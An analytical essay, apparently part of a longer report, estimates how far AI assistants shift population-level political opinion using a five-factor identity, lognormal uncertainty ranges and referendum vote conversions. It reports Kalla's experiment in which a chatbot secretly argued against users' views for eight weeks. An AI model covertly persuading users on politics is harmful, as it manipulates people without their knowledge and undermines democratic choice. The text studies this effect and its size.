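An assistant that people already use has no recruitment cost, so we can go straight to estimating how far it moves opinion, using the identity R × L × D × A × C. Suppose several popular assistants lean towards rent control, and a forecaster wants to know how much they raise the share of adults who support it. The estimate is in percentage points of adults who would change their yes-or-no answer. The inputs below are illustrative. Each is plausible given the evidence on that factor, but nobody has measured all five for the same assistant and issue.

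| Factor | Cautious case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| R, share of adults reached | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| L, survey effect | 2 pp | 5 pp |
| D, deflator | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A, accumulation factor | 0.4 | 2 |
| C, counterfactual factor | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Population shift | 0.02 pp | 2.9 pp |

Among 200 million adults, the cautious case means about 48,000 changed answers and the high case about 5.8 million.

The reach of 0.2 has a rough basis in surveys. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Pew figures showing that about half of American adults use chatbots and 42% of those users search for information with them. That is about 21% of adults, but many of their searches have nothing to do with politics, so 0.2 is less cautious than the column heading suggests. Reach would get to 0.6 only if political questions became a normal use of AI, or if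 the forecaster counted people who read AI summaries in search results. The forecaster would have to use a smaller L for those readers.

Ordinary assistants with a clear lean seem to shift opinions by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the values of L are based on that range. On the issues where researchers measured both shifts on the scale and switching, one point corresponded to about 1.0 to 1.4 pp of switching, so 2 to 4 points become roughly 2 to 5 pp. An A of 0.4 describes one conversation about a month ago, and an A of 2 describes regular conversations whose effects partly add up.

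### From two cases to a range

The high case is 120 times the cautious one. The range from 0.02 to 2.9 percentage points is too wide to be a sensible range of uncertainty, because its ends require all five factors to be low or all five to be high. If each factor independently had a 10% chance of falling below its cautious value, the chance of all five doing so would be one in 100,000.

A better method treats each factor as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that multiply and can't be negative. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

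ln(shift) = ln R + ln L + ln D + ln A + ln C

For independent quantities, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances. Suppose the forecaster is 80% sure that each factor lies between its two values in the table, with a 10% chance on either side. Let w be the logarithm of the high value divided by the low one. The variance of each factor's logarithm is then proportional to w², and the width of the 80% range for the result is

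W = √(w_R² + w_L² + w_D² + w_A² + w_C²)

| Factor | High value ÷ low value | w | w² | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 23% |
| L | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 16% |
| D | 2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 9% |
| A | 5 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 49% |
| C | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 4% |

The squares add up to 5.34, so W is 2.31 and the top of the range is about 10 times the bottom (e^2.31 ≈ 10). The middle of the range is the geometric mean of the cautious and high results, 0.26 pp, so the 80% range runs from 0.08 to 0.83 pp. Multiplying the extremes made the forecast look 12 times less certain than these inputs imply.

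The 0.26 pp estimate is a median. The mean is higher, about 0.4 pp, because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. The mean is the appropriate figure for calculating the expected number of changed answers. Both figures assume the direction of the lean is known. If the forecaster is only 80% sure of it, the expected shift falls from 0.4 to 0.24 pp.

#### The factor that contributes most

With these inputs, A accounts for about half of the uncertainty. If a long experiment gave A's exact value, the range would shrink from tenfold to about fivefold. Knowing C exactly would shrink it only to 9.6-fold.

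That ranking depends on the ranges chosen, and the range for C is too narrow. The evidence on what AI replaces is consistent with any value of C from 0 to 1, and sometimes with values outside that range. If C instead ranges from 0.1 to 1, it becomes the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 51% of the variance compared with 25% for A. The median falls to 0.13 pp, and the 80% range becomes 0.03 to 0.66 pp.

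A lognormal C can't be zero or negative, so this method excludes cases where an assistant replaces an equally or more slanted source. To include those cases, a forecaster can run a simulation that draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of results. The simulation could also cap R at 1, though with these inputs a lognormal R exceeds 1 less than 1% of the time.

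#### Factors that rise together

The range is also too narrow if the factors tend to rise together. People who come to rely on an assistant may ask it about politics more often, trust its answers more and read fewer newspapers, which would raise several factors at once. Each pair of factors whose logarithms have correlation ρ adds 2 × ρ × w₁ × w₂ to the formula for W².

| Correlation between every pair of factors | 80% range | Top ÷ bottom |
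|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 to 0.83 pp | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 to 1.3 pp | 26 |
| 1 | 0.02 to 2.9 pp | 120 |

Perfect correlation brings back the original two cases, since then the factors really are all low or all high together.

Some relationships between factors narrow the range instead. If AI use spreads mainly by adding people who ask one political question a year, R rises while the average A falls. A correlation of −0.5 between R and A, with the other factors independent, would narrow the range to 0.10–0.68 pp. The definition of R has a similar effect, because a broad definition includes less attentive people and should be paired with a lower D.

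#### The middle is not a best guess

The 0.26 pp estimate is the geometric mean of two illustrative cases. It implies a reach (R) of 0.35 and an A of 0.9, both high for an ordinary issue in 2026. Values closer to the evidence would be R = 0.2, L = 3 pp, D = 0.5, A = 0.6 and C = 0.5. Their product is 0.09 pp, or about 180,000 changed answers among 200 million adults. With the same tenfold uncertainty, the 80% range would be 0.03 to 0.29 pp.

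### A test against eight weeks of use

A recent field experiment offers a check on the factors that surveys leave out. Joshua Kalla, who worked on both of the studies by Chen and colleagues, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports that the hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

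We can test the identity against this result. L is 21 pp, and C is about 1 because the comparison group used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions. If the policy had come up with every participant, the cautious values of D and A would predict a shift of 2.5 pp and the middle values would predict 8 pp, both of which are too high.

But the policy probably didn't come up in every participant's conversations. If it arose about once every seven months, as in the earlier example of daily use, only about 24% of participants would have discussed it in eight weeks. The predictions then fall to 0.6 pp for the cautious values and 1.9 pp for the middle ones, and the 1 pp that Kalla found lies between them. The 24% is a guess, and replacing it with the chatbot's records of how often the subject arose would make this a much stricter test.

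The measured effect is imprecise. With three equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier answers, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations either way, more than twice the effect. Adjusting for earlier answers should narrow it, but the true effect could still be zero or a few times larger than the estimate. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose may also argue less forcefully than one that argues openly. If so, L accounts for part of the gap between 1 and 21 pp.

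Forecasters can also use the result as a shortcut. Hidden persuasion had about 5% of the open conversation's effect on the yes-or-no measure, and 9% when measured in standard deviations. For an ordinary assistant with an L of 3 pp, used by the 49% of American adults who use chatbots, those ratios give an estimate of 0.07 to 0.14 pp, or half that with a C of 0.5. R has to include all chatbot users because the ratios already account for users with whom the subject never came up. The estimate is close to the 0.09 pp above and well below the high case. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But eight weeks is too short to rule out a slow build-up over years.

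### From a shift in opinion to a result

A referendum makes the conversion into votes simple, because people vote on the policy itself. Suppose 10 million people vote on rent control, and without AI it would lose by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of 100,000 votes. If the people whom the assistants persuade vote like everyone else, the shifts have these effects:

| Estimate | Shift | Voters who switch | Change in margin | Result |
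|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious case | 0.02 pp | 2,400 | 4,800 | Loses |
| Values closest to the evidence | 0.09 pp | 9,000 | 18,000 | Loses |
| Middle of the two cases | 0.26 pp | 26,000 | 53,000 | Loses |
| High case | 2.9 pp | 288,000 | 576,000 | Wins |

To reverse the result, the assistants need to cause a shift of more than 0.5 pp. The chance of this is about 24% under the distribution with a median of 0.26 pp, rising to 31% if every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.3. It is about 3% under the distribution with a median of 0.09 pp and the original spread. The choice of central values matters much more here than the correlations.

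Even these chances are too high for most referendums, because they apply only when the assistants lean towards the losing side and the vote is this close. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the result would not change even in the high case.

Estimates for elections between candidates need a smaller L. Chatbots told to persuade shifted stated votes in the US presidential race by 1.4 to 2.1 pp, and ordinary assistants seem to have a quarter to half of that effect. With an L of 0.7 pp, an R of 0.1 and the same D, A and C as in the 0.09 pp estimate, the shift is 0.01 pp. Among 10 million voters, about 1,000 would switch, changing the margin by about 2,000 votes.

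A campaign's own chatbot could have a larger effect on the voters it reaches, particularly on ballot measures. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that the effects in an experiment on a Massachusetts measure reached double digits on a 0–100 scale, several times the effects for presidential candidates.

### What others expect

Most published expectations of AI's influence are stated in words, not numbers, and "small" or "large" can refer to the effect on one listener or on a country. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will be difficult to achieve even if AI use becomes widespread, because most people will keep consuming little political news. In the identity, this corresponds to low R and low A, which is consistent with the 0.09 pp estimate. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues see more danger in AI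 helping weaker groups to produce and monitor content, and in governments building their preferred narratives into the technology.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated AI's effect on elections. Some of its best evidence comes from a field experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effects. If each advertisement had added 0.01 pp and nothing had faded, the total would have been about 7.5 pp. The minimal effects are a good reason to doubt high values of A for messages that people don't choose, but they are weaker evidence about answers to questions people asked. Simon's later essay, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), accepts that recent models are persuasive and identifies getting people's attention as the harder problem.

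In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects in the 2026 midterms and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI persuasion should have helped Republicans beat their polls. But a shift of 0.26 pp changes a margin by only about half a point, which is too small to detect in polls that were off by four. The result is some evidence against an effect of several points, but not against the estimates above. It also concerns advertisements made with AI, which may persuade no better than other advertisements.

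His figures on reach are more useful. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to a chatbot's texts, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would have 1,700 to 3,400 long exchanges. With the 2.5 pp effect used earlier for such exchanges, it would gain about 40 to 85 votes. It would gain 125 to 500 at the response rates that a texting company reported.

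Others expect much more. Bailey and Torres think chatbots will inevitably affect elections as they replace search engines, and describe the effects on voters as measurable and durable. Tadepalli quotes Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and Elon Musk, who wrote in October 2026 that very persuasive superintelligences would win over many people at once, possibly including himself. In a large survey that Simon and Altay cite, 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. This doesn't show how large an effect they expect, because someone could reasonably be very concerned about a 5 pp shift while giving it only a 2% chance.

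These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Altman's prediction is about L, while Nyhan and colleagues are mainly describing the other factors. AI already persuades better than elite debaters in text conversations. But even an L of 25 pp gives a population shift of only 0.3 pp with the cautious values of R, D, A and C, compared with 14 pp with the high ones. For a forecast, the important disagreement is over whether people will give persuasive systems much more of their attention than they do now.

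Chen and colleagues surveyed 12 experts, whose median estimate of 14% implies that a video that shifts opinion by 16 pp in a survey would shift its real viewers' opinion by about 2.2 pp a day later. No one has tested that prediction against a matching YouTube campaign.

Forecasts about assistants would be easier to score if they named an experiment in advance. For example, a forecaster could give the probability that a repeat of Kalla's study, lasting a year instead of eight weeks, finds a shift of more than 3 pp. Someone who uses the middle values of D and A, and expects the subject to come up for 80% of participants over the year, should predict a shift of about 6 pp. With the cautious values, the prediction is 2 pp.
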